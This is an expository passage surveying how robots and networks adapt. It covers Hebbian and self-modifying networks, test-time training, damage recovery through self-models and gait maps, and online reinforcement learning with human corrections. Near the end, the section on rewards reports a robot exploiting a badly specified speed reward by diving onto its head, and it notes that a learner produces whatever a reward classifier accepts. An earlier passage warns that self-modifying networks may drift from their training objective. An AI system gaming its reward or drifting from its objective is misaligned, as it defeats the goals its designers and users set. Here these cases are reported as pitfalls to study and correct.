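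Najarro and Risi did interrupt some walks in other ways. They set a third of the weights to zero, and the network recovered within a few steps. When they locked all the motors for 100 steps, the robot was walking normally again about 50 steps after they released them.

### Weights that swing with the gait

A robot's network can change its weights as the robot walks without learning anything from walking. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) studied Hebbian networks in simulation and found that the weights often rose and fell in time with the legs. When they paused the updates in one such network, the simulated runner could no longer move, so the changing weights were helping to produce its steps. They concluded that evolution had tuned this rhythm and had not created a way of learning.

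Updating less often and averaging the activity at each connection over several steps made the weights settle. Once they had settled, pausing the updates had little effect. In one run, a simulated runner hit a hanging 50-kilogram weight that had not been there during evolution. Its network's weights changed briefly, it recovered its gait, and the network's weights returned almost exactly to their earlier values. This stability is useful, but it means the network's weights kept almost no trace of the collision.

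Najarro and Risi's robot falls between these cases. Its weights also followed an oscillating path, but the robot still walked well if the researchers froze the weights after the first 30 to 80 steps.

Dittrich and colleagues also evolved networks for a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. Of 60 attempts, 47 produced a stable walk, and in 38 of these the weights kept oscillating. In a separate test with damaged legs, a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did better on the kinds of damage included in its training, while the Hebbian networks did better on new kinds. This matches the trade-off Najarro and Risi found.

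### Plastic networks on physical robots

Hebbian networks had previously controlled simple wheeled robots. Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) used them on two more complex machines in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*: a six-legged robot resembling a dung beetle, with 18 motorised joints, and a four-legged one resembling a gecko, with 16. The researchers evolved the learning rules entirely in simulation, on flat ground and with undamaged bodies, then transferred them to the physical robots, where the weights continued to change as the robots walked.

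The beetle robot's network had 4,352 changing weights and 21,760 evolved numbers that stayed fixed. With the best Hebbian network, the robot walked at about 7 centimetres a second. Two networks with frozen weights had done about as well in simulation, but the physical robot barely moved in 20 seconds when it used them. One of the two had a short-term memory of 120 changing numbers, so a small amount of changing memory was not enough to overcome the differences between the simulated and real robots.

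Leung and colleagues trained all the networks without randomising the simulated robot's weight distribution, joints or friction. Engineers often vary such properties during training to prepare a policy for a physical robot, and the frozen networks might have done much better if trained this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that plasticity can work without randomised training, but not that it works better than randomised training.

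The gecko robot walked at about 12 centimetres a second on flat ground and 6 on wooden blocks of different heights. Its speed was about 5 when the researchers locked all the joints of one leg, and 4 when they locked both front legs. They tested only the Hebbian network on this robot, so the results do not show how much of its resilience came from plasticity and how much from having four legs.

The beetle robot started walking when its feet touched the floor. When someone picked it up, it stopped walking and its weights stopped oscillating at the same moment. This behavior in a physical machine fits Dittrich and colleagues' view that changing weights can help produce a gait.

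### Nested learning and Hope

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) extended the self-referential approach to language models. In *Nested Learning*, they argue that a model is a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. They see only two speeds in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its attention mechanism responds to every new piece of text, while its remaining weights never change after training.

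Their architecture, Hope, adds intermediate update speeds. One part is a chain of blocks, some of which update often and others rarely, so a slow block may still hold information that a fast one has lost. The other part is a self-modifying set of small networks, called memories, that produce the keys, the values, the learning rate and a factor that controls how much old content to keep. Each memory also computes the target for its own update, much as Irie and colleagues' matrix does with its query. Fixed weights produce the queries, which is the one exception Behrouz and colleagues name.

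The researchers trained Hope models with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. The largest averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans, an earlier architecture without these additions, and 53.4 for a transformer. When they froze the weights that produce the values, reasoning accuracy fell from 58.1 to 55.1 per cent, which suggests that self-modification contributed to the result. The transformer was still better at recalling details from a short text.

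Hope's results on learning several things in succession provide less evidence about self-modification. In one test, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its input. An ordinary model's translations became much worse when it had to learn both, while those of a model with three extra levels of memory became only slightly worse. But the model with extra memory combined the chain of blocks with ordinary attention and did not include the self-modifying part.

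All these experiments used text. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part to images and reports that the unrestricted update hindered stable operation. It adds a scheme that regulates the size of each step, which gives more control over how the network changes itself.

### Test-time training

Test-time training updates a network's weights while the network is in use, using unlabelled data. The network trains on a task whose answers are already in the data, such as predicting a missing part of an image. According to *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026), researchers first used this method to adapt a model to unfamiliar data, and later used the changing weights as a form of memory.

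*RoboTTT* (2026) uses this kind of memory in robot policies. A small network inside the policy has fast weights, while the remaining slow weights stay frozen as the robot works. At each time step, the policy updates the fast weights to link a key computed from the latest observations to a value. It then uses the updated network to help predict the next movements. According to the survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the fast weights can summarise 8,000 time steps, and robots discard such temporary weights afterwards.

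*WAM-TTT* (2026) trains a robot's fast weights on a few videos of people before the robot moves, then holds them constant while it acts. The large model around them, the starting values of the fast weights and the part that produces the movements stay frozen throughout. The robot can therefore learn behaviour from a new video even though none of its parameters change while it carries out the task.

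Behrouz and colleagues regard such methods as a kind of temporary learning, because the network loses what it has learned when the input that produced it is removed. A robot that starts each job with the same fast weights has to adapt again for each one.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) changes the policy itself. The researchers attached metal weights to the two left legs of a physical Go2, another four-legged robot from Unitree, and let its policy adapt for four minutes on its onboard computer. A second network, the critic, predicted the robot's future reward, and the learning rule used these predictions to change the policy. The critic stayed frozen, so the standard for judging the robot's walking came from earlier training. The researchers report better walking after adaptation, but they adapted the robot only once, and each trial lasted three seconds.

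### Whether a network can modify all of itself

Irie and colleagues write that a self-referential network can keep "modifying all of itself during runtime". This is true of the numbers in the self-referential matrix. The update formula applies to every row, including those that produce the key, query and learning rate, whereas the slow weights in a fast-weight network stay frozen.

The rest of the network's weights stayed fixed. For the video games, this included a 15-layer vision network before the self-referential layers and an output layer after them. Irie and colleagues say that their method could in principle replace any weight matrix, but that applying it to the vision layers would need specially written software. Najarro and Risi also left the vision layers fixed when they used a Hebbian network to drive a simulated car.

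| System | Changes while running | Stays fixed | What set the fixed numbers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irie and colleagues | all weights in the self-referential layers | update formula, starting weights, vision network | gradient descent | images and video games |
| Najarro and Risi | the walking robot's 12,288 weights | form of the rule, 61,440 coefficients | evolution | simulated robot |
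| Leung and colleagues | the beetle robot's 4,352 weights | form of the rule, 21,760 evolved numbers | evolution in simulation | physical robots |
| Behrouz and colleagues | memories and, more slowly, other blocks | update formula, starting states, weights that produce queries | gradient descent | text |
| *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* | policy weights | learning rule, critic | earlier training | simulated and physical robots |

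The update formula also limits what the matrix can become. If both weights in a row of the 2 × 2 block are 5, that row can never change. The entries of φ(k) add up to 1, as do those of φ(q), so the row returns 5 for every key and query, and the difference is always zero. Two rows of the block that start out identical also stay identical whatever the input, because the formula changes them in the same way. Training is unlikely to produce a starting matrix with either kind of row. The formula cannot add a row, a layer or a sensor.

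One reply is that a fixed formula need not restrict the network much, since a computer's processor has a fixed set of instructions and can still run an enormous variety of programs. The comparison partly holds, because the same formula produces different learning behaviour from different starting matrices. But the starting matrix came from training on tasks that people chose, and Irie and colleagues restored it at the start of every game, erasing the network's changes from the previous one. When they also reset the changes at regular intervals during a game, the score on new levels fell from 20.0 to 16.1, close to the score of the version without self-modification. The benefit thus depended on changes that built up during a single game.

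These limits do not guarantee that a network will keep doing what its designers trained it to do. Irie and colleagues warn that its changes to itself may not preserve its original training objective in the long run. The formula moves the matrix towards whatever target the matrix has produced, without checking whether that target still serves the task.

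## Robots that recover from damage by modelling or testing their own bodies

A damaged robot has to check whether its behaviour still achieves the task, because movements that used to work may now fail. Robots that recover from damage compare the expected result of a movement with what their sensors measured, and use the difference to find another way to move.

In two experiments, damaged robots walked again using gaits that nobody had written. In 2006, a four-legged robot worked out how its body had changed and planned a gait for the new body. In 2014, a six-legged robot recovered without diagnosing its damage, by testing gaits that a computer had prepared beforehand.

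### Choosing between models of the body

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built the four-legged robot at Cornell University. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its self-model was a simulated body made of connected limbs, which a person could inspect on a screen. At first the robot's software had no information about how its limbs were connected, so it considered any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including chains and branching trees. It then followed a loop:

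1. The robot makes a random movement, and its sensors record how the main body tilts.
2. The software searches for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in much the same way.
3. It looks for a new movement on which these candidates disagree as much as possible.
4. The robot performs that movement, and the software revises the candidates to fit all the measurements so far.

The robot repeats the last two steps until it has made 16 movements. Suppose three candidates predict tilts of 10, 11 and 10 degrees for one movement, and −8, 2 and 15 degrees for another. The first movement would provide little information, because any result would leave the three about equally plausible. If the robot makes the second and tilts by 14 degrees, the first two candidates are clearly wrong.

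After the last movement, the software tests gaits on the most accurate model, and the robot performs the one that moves the model forward best.

Bongard's team ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions in which the robot moved at random. All three used 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations. The full procedure found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the random versions. Choosing informative movements helped, but the robot still got the arrangement wrong in more than half the runs.

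The robot could not directly check whether its model was right. The candidates tended to disagree less when their errors were smaller, although the correlation was moderate (0.425). The researchers therefore picked the run in which the candidates agreed most and used its best model. The software used this model to produce 30 gaits, and the physical robot performed them all. It generally moved forward, though not exactly as far as the model had predicted. Thirty random movement patterns did not show this forward trend.

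The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The software started again from the good model, but its problem was now easier because the arrangement of limbs was fixed and it could change only their sizes. After 16 more movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length, which was actually 9.7 centimetres, was wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions. With the revised model, the robot found a new gait and moved forward again. The evidence is stronger for the length estimates, which came from 90 runs, than for the recovered gait, which the team illustrated with an example.

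The restriction to limb sizes also limited what the robot could diagnose. Its models could represent a shorter leg, but not a jammed motor.

Bongard told Scientific American that a robot recovering by trial and error might previously have attempted hundreds of thousands of movements. He said a planetary rover cannot risk that because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". His robot did most of its testing in simulation, running nearly 300,000 model evaluations and making 16 physical movements.

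### A map of gaits computed before the damage

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, showed that physical trial and error can work with very few trials if a computer has run enough simulations beforehand. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors and a depth camera, which its onboard computer used to estimate its walking speed.

A gait for this robot consists of 36 numbers, six for each leg, which determine how far the joints swing and when. Each number can take 21 values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits. To make the search manageable, the researchers sorted gaits by the proportion of time that each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Five values for each of six legs give 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. They called the result a behaviour-performance map. Each cell stores the fastest gait found of one kind and its simulated speed.

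An algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the map, starting with 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly copies a stored gait, gives each of its 36 numbers a 5 per cent chance of changing, and simulates the result for five seconds. It stores the new gait in its cell if the cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million rounds, which took one computer about two weeks, the map contained roughly 13,000 gaits. Engineers have to do this only once for each robot design.

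MAP-Elites keeps the best gait of every kind because a gait that is mediocre on six legs may be among the best on five. An ordinary search for the fastest gait would discard most of them.

This robot also depended on a model of its body, but engineers had built the model and the robot never revised it. Cully and colleagues had weighed the real robot's parts and entered the masses into the simulator, where the simulated robot remained undamaged.

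### Testing a few gaits and revising the predictions

When the robot's speed falls below a threshold set by the user, it tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest and measures the result. The software then corrects its predictions for all the other gaits. After a single test, the new prediction for a gait x is approximately

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, x₁) · (m₁ − P(x₁))

where P(x) is the speed stored in the map, x₁ is the gait that the robot has tested, and m₁ is its measured speed. The similarity k is 1 for identical gaits and approaches 0 for very different ones. After several tests, a method called Gaussian process regression combines the corrections and takes into account how similar the tested gaits are to each other.

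With the settings that Cully and colleagues chose, k is about 0.75 for two gaits that differ by 0.25 in the contact time of one leg. If one gait always keeps a leg on the ground and the other never uses that leg, k is at most 0.06.

A single failure can rule out a whole family of similar gaits. Suppose the map predicts 30 centimetres a second for the first gait, but the damaged robot manages only 10, an error of −20. The predicted speed of a similar gait, with a k of 0.75, drops by 15, from 29 to 14. The predicted speed of a very different gait, with a k of 0.06, drops by only about 1, from 25 to 24, so the robot tries that one next.

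The software also gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is uncertain, so that it does not keep testing similar ones. It stops after 20 tests, or sooner if the robot has measured a speed of at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

The researchers ran this search 40 times in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed after the search with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait, in which the robot lifts three legs at a time.

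| Condition | Standard gait (cm/s) | Gait after the search (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 24 | 32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 4 | 24 |
| One leg without power | 3 | 22 |
| One leg missing | 4 | 21 |
| Two legs missing | 5 | 17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 12 | 30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the search took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. The slowest 5 per cent of searches took 134 seconds or more, so the paper's claim of recovery in less than two minutes is true of most searches but not all. Only 2 of the 240 searches reached the limit of 20 trials.

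The standard gait is easy to beat on a damaged robot, because its designers made it for an intact one and nothing adjusted it afterwards. Better evidence for the value of the map comes from a simulation in which the researchers applied the same kind of search directly to the 36 numbers, without a map, and did not find a working gait. The way they described the gaits mattered less, since six descriptions picked at random from 63 gave broadly similar results.

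The method also worked on an eight-joint robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 kinds of damage, the arm usually found a way to do this in less than 30 seconds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), which proposes a rival method, objects that Gaussian processes require heavy computation and that the approach fails on unknown, changing terrain. The first objection matters little for this robot, because the calculation after damage involves at most 20 tests and most of the computation takes place beforehand. The second is more serious. Cully and colleagues' robot found good gaits on slopes in simulation, but it searched separately on each slope. If the ground changed during a search, the robot could mistake a good gait on difficult ground for a bad gait.

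### Self-models learned from camera images

Lipson continued to work on self-models, but used neural networks instead of explicit simulated bodies. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) describes a robot arm with four joints that learns its shape from a single fixed camera.

The camera photographs the arm in many positions, and software reduces each picture to a silhouette. The network takes the joint angles and the coordinates of a point in space, and predicts whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera could see it there. The software combines these predictions along each line of sight into a predicted silhouette, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes. The researchers used 10,000 images for training and validation, and another 2,000 for testing.

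The trained model can also guide movement. The software keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the joint angles by gradient descent until the predicted position of the arm's tip matches the target. The physical arm followed a spiral this way, and in another test moved around an obstacle.

To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues replaced one link of the arm with a bent one. The predicted images no longer matched the camera's, which revealed that something had changed. They then retrained the model on sets of 10 to 10,000 new images, and its predictions improved. They measured recovery by comparing images, so the test shows that the self-model recovered, but not how well the bent arm could work.

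The method uses some prior knowledge of how the arm moves, although the paper presents it as needing none. The software contains the rotation formulas for the first two joints, so only the effects of the other two had to come entirely from the images.

*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) came closer to the 2006 experiment. Its four-legged robot has 12 joints and an onboard camera pointed at the ground. A network takes five successive images and a proposed set of motor commands and predicts how far the robot will move and turn. About five times a second, the software compares 100 proposals and carries out the best one.

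The researchers cut the end of one hind leg in half, and the robot began to veer to the right. It then moved at random for about 30 minutes and collected 7,000 steps of data. A second network used the images to estimate how the robot had moved at each step, and these estimates were the targets for retraining the self-model. Afterwards the robot walked forward again.

This took far more data than the 16 movements in 2006. The comparison is rough, because the two models predict different things, but built-in assumptions probably explain much of the gap. The 2006 software already had the body's layout and had to work out only the sizes of the limbs. The newer network had to learn how thousands of weights should change, and no part of it represents a leg or its length. Its first training also relied on knowledge of the body, since the researchers had entered the robot's shape and measured masses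 into the simulator that produced the training data.

Both of these systems had only one body to model. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a robot first find out which body in a camera image was its own. They used a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and a fixed camera in front of it. Each image contained two silhouettes, with no label indicating which was the robot's.

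The network was trained to match the robot's joint readings with silhouettes recorded at the same moment. The readings should fit one of the two silhouettes from that moment but will rarely fit those from other moments, so the network learns to pick out the body that moves with the readings. It chose correctly in 99.7 per cent of test images that showed the robot with a person. In simulation, it scored 99.5 per cent when the second body was an identical robot, so it was not simply recognising what a robot looks like. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the same images and joint angles, scored 43 and 62 per cent on the two tests, where guessing would give 50.

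Chen and colleagues then used the chosen silhouettes to train a three-dimensional self-model like the arm's. The model's quality depended on choosing the right silhouettes. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong silhouette in a tenth of the training images, the model's overlap with the robot's real outline fell from 0.90 to 0.87, and with half of them wrong it fell to 0.11. Using the accurate model, the robot brought its hand to within 10 centimetres of a target in 44 of 50 attempts. The model covers shape but not gravity or contact, so the robot needed physical support when it copied whole-body movements. The researchers tested reaching, avoiding an obstacle and copying a person, but not recovery from damage.

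### What "self-aware" means in reports of this work

Journalists often call such robots self-aware. Riddle (2026), in *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans*, a story for the American broadcaster NPR, puts the term in quotation marks and describes an advance that would let robots work out complex tasks on their own. This means learning with little help, which does not require a self-model. The two grippers, for example, learned how hard to squeeze without any representation of their own bodies.

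The researchers Hu, Lin and Lipson also use the term, describing a robot's ability to predict its own movements from vision as a leap towards self-awareness. They compare their robot arm to a person looking in a mirror, but acknowledge that robots are far more limited than living things. They use self-awareness of the body to mean having a model of its shape and movements.

The experiment tested less than the comparison with a mirror suggests. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror has to discover that the moving figure is its own body. The arm was black and blue, stood against a plain background and was the only thing that moved. The researchers' software extracted it from every picture, so the arm never had to identify itself.

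Chen and colleagues' humanoid did have to pick out its own body. They define "self" narrowly, as whichever visible body changes in agreement with the robot's internal readings, and by this definition the robot can distinguish itself from others very reliably. Their experiments, like the others, measured how accurately a robot predicts or identifies its body. None tested whether it has experiences or any further understanding of itself.

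### What each robot acquired after the damage

After the four-legged robot of 2006 lost part of a leg, it used its own movements to make a new estimate of the leg's length. Its software then searched on the revised model and found a gait that had not existed before. The designers had supplied the kinds of body that the model could represent, the search procedure and the goal of moving forward.

The six-legged robot acquired much less of its new gait after the damage, because all 36 of the gait's numbers were already in the map. In the tests with a missing leg, for example, the fast gaits that remained were mostly those that used that leg least, and MAP-Elites had found them while the simulated robot still had all six legs. After the damage, the robot gained only the speeds it measured, typically eight, and the corrected predictions that led it to the right gait. Its designers had not written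 that gait either, but they had chosen the algorithm that produced it and the simulated body on which the algorithm tested it.

An engineer with the map could therefore list in advance every gait that the six-legged robot might adopt. Nobody had such a list for the four-legged robot, although an engineer could have made a rough one by simulating every leg at many possible lengths. This difference arose partly because one team's computer searched for gaits before the damage and the other's searched afterwards. Neither team could have supplied information about the actual damage, so each robot had to get it from its own trials.

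The walking robot with the camera is closer to the 2006 case. It changed the weights of its self-model after the damage, then used the new predictions to choose each movement. But it chose from movements proposed by a gait generator, which the researchers had designed to avoid useless or dangerous ones.

The two classic methods also fail in different ways. If a motor jams, the 2006 software can only search for limb sizes that would fit the measurements, so it may plan a gait for a body the robot does not have. The six-legged robot does not need to diagnose the fault, and it recovered when one leg had no power. But it cannot create new gaits after the damage, so if none of the 13,000 in its map works, it uses the best one it has tried.

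## A single robot learning by trial and error

The six-legged robot could only choose among gaits that a computer had found before the damage. In online reinforcement learning, a robot's own trials change the weights of its policy, so it can learn movements that nobody stored in advance. This takes thousands of movements, whereas the six-legged robot usually needed about eight tests. Many researchers have preferred to train in simulation, but since 2022 several teams have trained single robots to walk in an hour or less, or to assemble parts in an hour or two, with people preparing the task and standing by.

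### One cycle of learning

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained an A1, a four-legged Unitree robot with 12 motorised joints. The robot acted 20 times a second, so each cycle lasted 0.05 seconds:

1. **Act.** The policy receives the robot's tilt, speed, joint angles, foot contacts and previous action, and outputs a target angle for each joint. An ordinary controller turns the targets into motor torques.
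2. **Record.** The sensors measure what happened.
3. **Score.** The software calculates a reward, mainly from the robot's estimated forward speed.
4. **Store.** The observation, action, reward and next observation go into a replay buffer, a growing store of past experience.
5. **Update the value estimate.** The software draws records from the buffer and adjusts the critic, the network that predicts future reward. It does this 20 times.
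6. **Update the policy.** It adjusts the policy once, towards actions to which the critic gives a higher value.
7. **Act again.** The next action comes from the new weights.

The updates ran on a laptop with one graphics processor. The cycle requires 400 critic updates a second, and the laptop could run 2,400. The robot learned to walk in fewer than 20,000 cycles. For the first 1,000, it took random actions and the software made no updates. The software therefore changed the policy up to about 19,000 times and the critic up to about 380,000 times.

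In step 5, the target for the critic is

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the critic's value for the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next value is 6, the target is 6.4. If the critic had predicted 5, its prediction moves towards 6.4. This update uses the critic's own prediction in place of most of G, the reward that the robot actually goes on to collect, which the rule V ← V + α(G − V) requires. The robot can therefore learn from a single step, but errors in the critic can also spread from one prediction to the next.

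Other systems divide acting and training differently. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. One process controls the robot, while another holds the buffer, trains the networks and periodically sends new weights to the first. Neither has to wait for the other. As and colleagues update the networks only between attempts. Their race car receives 60 commands a second and drives for 250 steps, or about four seconds. The software then makes 1,250 critic updates and 62 policy updates before the next attempt. The policy stays fixed while the car is moving, as it would in a robot that had finished learning.

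### Walking after an hour, then after twenty minutes

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) also used an A1 and trained it without a simulator or demonstrations. The robot started on its back. After five minutes it could roll over and land on its feet, and 20 minutes later it could stand. After about an hour it walked at the intended speed with a pronking gait, in which all four feet leave the ground together. The researchers then knocked it over repeatedly with a pole, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

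Their software also learned a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action and the reward it will bring. The software trained the policy on predicted sequences of 16 steps, so the robot needed fewer real movements to learn. The four-legged robot of 2006 used its self-model in a similar way, but that model described only its body, while a world model covers whatever affects the sensors.

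Wu and colleagues compared this with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method without a world model. With that method, the robot learned to roll over in the same hour but not to stand. Two months later, Smith and colleagues reported that their A1 walked after 20 minutes of training with an improved version of Soft Actor-Critic. The main improvements were more critic updates per action and a technique that kept these from destabilising the critic. So a world model is not essential for learning to walk quickly. The two training times are not directly comparable, though, because the robot in *DayDreamer* also had to learn how to get up, while Smith and colleagues' robot used a separate policy for that from an earlier project.

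Both teams measured reward and speed, but neither reported a success rate for walking. The one-hour figure in *DayDreamer* comes from a single training run. Smith and colleagues trained their robot four times on foam tiles, and it learned to walk every time. They also trained it on a thick mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and deep bark, each time in about 20 minutes. On the bark, where its legs sank halfway in, it learned to kick up its front feet and dig its way forward. The code and the reward were the same as on the tiles, so the difference in gait came from the ground, much as the difference between the two grippers came from the objects they had handled.

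Robot arms took longer to learn. One in *DayDreamer* needed eight hours to learn to move balls between two bins at 2.5 a minute. After ten hours, a slower arm could move a soft object 3.1 times a minute, about as fast as when a person operated it. Both arms relied on a camera and earned a reward only when they gripped or released something, so they learned little from most of their early movements.

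### Assembly with human corrections

Luo and colleagues reduced the time for such tasks by having a person help during training. The person first operates the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples train a classifier, a network that predicts from the camera images whether the task is complete, and its output is the reward. The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.

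After that the robot practises by itself, and the person takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something it cannot recover from. The software keeps the demonstrations in one store and the robot's own experience in another. It adds these corrections to both stores and draws equally from the two in every update. Corrections are frequent at first, then become rarer and eventually stop.

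The table gives results for five of the tasks, each from 100 trials after training. The comparison policies imitated people. They had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of corrections, but no reward.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation (%) | Success with HIL-SERL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 100 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
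| Fitting a panel to a car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Picking up a USB plug and inserting it | 2.5 | 26 | 100 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 100 |

The robots also worked faster than the imitators, taking 5.4 seconds on average instead of 9.6. This is because the factor γ makes an earlier reward count for more, so training favors leaving out the hesitations that an imitator copies from its demonstrator. When someone forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot picked the object up again. Luo and colleagues attribute this recovery to the robot's own exploration during training.

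Without human demonstrations or corrections, the method never succeeded on any of the three tasks in this test. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts with the memory card and none with the dashboard. It reached 100 per cent at flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that is hard for a person to correct halfway through.

Too much help can also cause problems. If a person often takes over for a long time and finishes the job, the critic learns to predict success from the poor position the robot had left things in. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend short, specific corrections.

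HIL-SERL's perfect scores have not carried over to every laboratory. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues, a different group based at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested it on five new tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and routing a cable. It succeeded in 0 to 16.7 per cent of attempts, depending on the task, and imitation with corrections did better on all five. The group's own method succeeded in 91.7 to 100 per cent of attempts and needed 18 to 63 minutes of training to reach 90 per cent. Their method learns from successful human actions how valuable each situation is, and mostly restricts the robot's search to actions similar to those a person has taken.

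These results come from the developers of a rival method, who adapted HIL-SERL to their own robot. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of the finished policies, not repeated training, so it doesn't show how much luck affects a training run. Training time may also explain part of the gap, since each of the 2024 tasks took at least an hour. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that HIL-SERL will master any new task in an afternoon.

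### How further training can destroy a skill

The robots in these experiments started with untrained policies. As and colleagues instead started with policies that already worked in simulation, since it seems wasteful to learn on a real machine what a simulator could have taught. In more than 100 training runs on their arm, race car and four-legged Go1, they found that simply continuing to train often makes the robot worse. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network had learned. The term often refers to losing an old task while learning a new one, but here the robot gets worse at the same task it is practicing.

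The problem starts with the critic, which learned its values in the simulator. On the real machine, tyres slide and grippers slip in ways that the simulator did not reproduce, so some values are too high. The policy shifts towards the overrated actions, which take the robot into situations that were rare in training. The critic is even less accurate there, so the next update makes the problem worse. This is the "downward spiral" that As and colleagues describe. In a simulated test with the race car, the critic's overestimates spread as the driving deteriorated.

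Their analysis gives a limit on how far a faulty critic can distort one policy update:

distortion ≤ β · c · qᴹ · e

Here e is the critic's error at the start, M is the number of critic updates before each policy update, and q is the largest fraction of the error that can remain after one critic update. The policy's learning rate is β, and c measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic. If q is 0.9, at most 90 per cent of the error remains after one critic update and at most 12 per cent after 20. The formula assumes that each update brings the critic closer to the right values, which holds only if the critic is already fairly close to them.

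For this reason, the researchers updated the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and with a much lower learning rate. This was the most important choice in the study. When they updated both networks equally often and with the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved.

Old data also helped. The software can start by drawing half of its training examples from earlier experience, then gradually switch to new data alone, which keeps the critic's targets from changing abruptly. This experience can come from the simulator or from previous runs on the real robot, and each robot did better as the researchers kept data from more runs. If no old data are available, the robot can collect some with its initial policy before learning starts. The Go1 and the car needed this step to avoid a drop in performance, but the arm did not.

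A more drastic protection is to freeze most of the network. RLT (2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a small part online and freezes the large model, so trial and error cannot overwrite what the large model has learned. The small part can still learn something harmful, but the developers can discard it and keep the original model. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reports that other groups have fine-tuned VLAs with human corrections and reinforcement learning.

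### What people still supply

All four experiments depended on choices and work that the training time leaves out.

| | Reward | Resets | Limits on movement | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, walking | formula for posture and speed | person moves the robot at the edge of the area | filter removes abrupt motor commands | none |
| Smith and colleagues | formula for speed, with a penalty for turning | separate policy after falls; person at the edge of the area | narrow range of joint angles | none for walking |
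| Luo and colleagues | classifier for each task | script or person | controller limits commands during contact | demonstrations, and corrections in most tasks |
| As and colleagues | formula for each task | person after each attempt | person supervises | policy trained in simulation |

Rewards are easy to get wrong. Smith and colleagues first rewarded forward speed as measured from the robot's own body. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because as it pitched over, "forward" pointed at the floor and it was moving quickly in that direction. They changed the formula to count only speed along the ground. A classifier carries a similar risk, since the robot learns to produce whatever the classifier accepts. Luo and colleagues report that their classifier was more than 95 per cent accurate, and they collected extra examples where it made mistakes.

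The range of permitted actions matters just as much. In simulation, Smith and colleagues' robot learned steadily when each joint was confined to a small range around a standing pose, but made no progress when its joints could move freely. The restriction rules out many useless movements, along with any good gait that needs a wider swing. The team also compared training methods and controller settings in simulation before training the real robot. The robot therefore learned its policy from scratch, but in a set-up that engineers had already tuned for learning.

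### Why most learning still happens before deployment

The common approach to walking robots, as Wu and colleagues describe it, is to train a policy on large amounts of simulated data with varied physics, freeze it, and install it on the robot. Smith and colleagues cite a policy for the A1 that used 1.2 billion simulated steps, which a simulator can produce in a day but a real robot would need about four and a half months to collect. For walking on ordinary ground, further training may add little to such a policy. When a policy trained on the usual range of speeds worked well on a real Go1 straight away, As and colleagues trained one on a narrower range so that online learning would have something to improve.

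Online learning also needs a reward, and outside the laboratory there may be no one to provide it. A household robot would need a way to tell whether it had done each chore properly, such as putting away the dishes. Many hours of trial and error also wear out the hardware. Using more robots gathers experience faster but does not remove the human work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots improve a shared policy, but people still label each attempt and reset the scene.

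Test results also apply only to the weights that were tested. Luo and colleagues recorded 100 successes out of 100 with policies that had finished training. If the robot kept learning at work, each update would produce an untested policy. Experiments by As and colleagues show that an update can do serious damage. Updating after every action is also impractical when the network is large or the robot needs commands very quickly. Freezing the policy avoids both problems.

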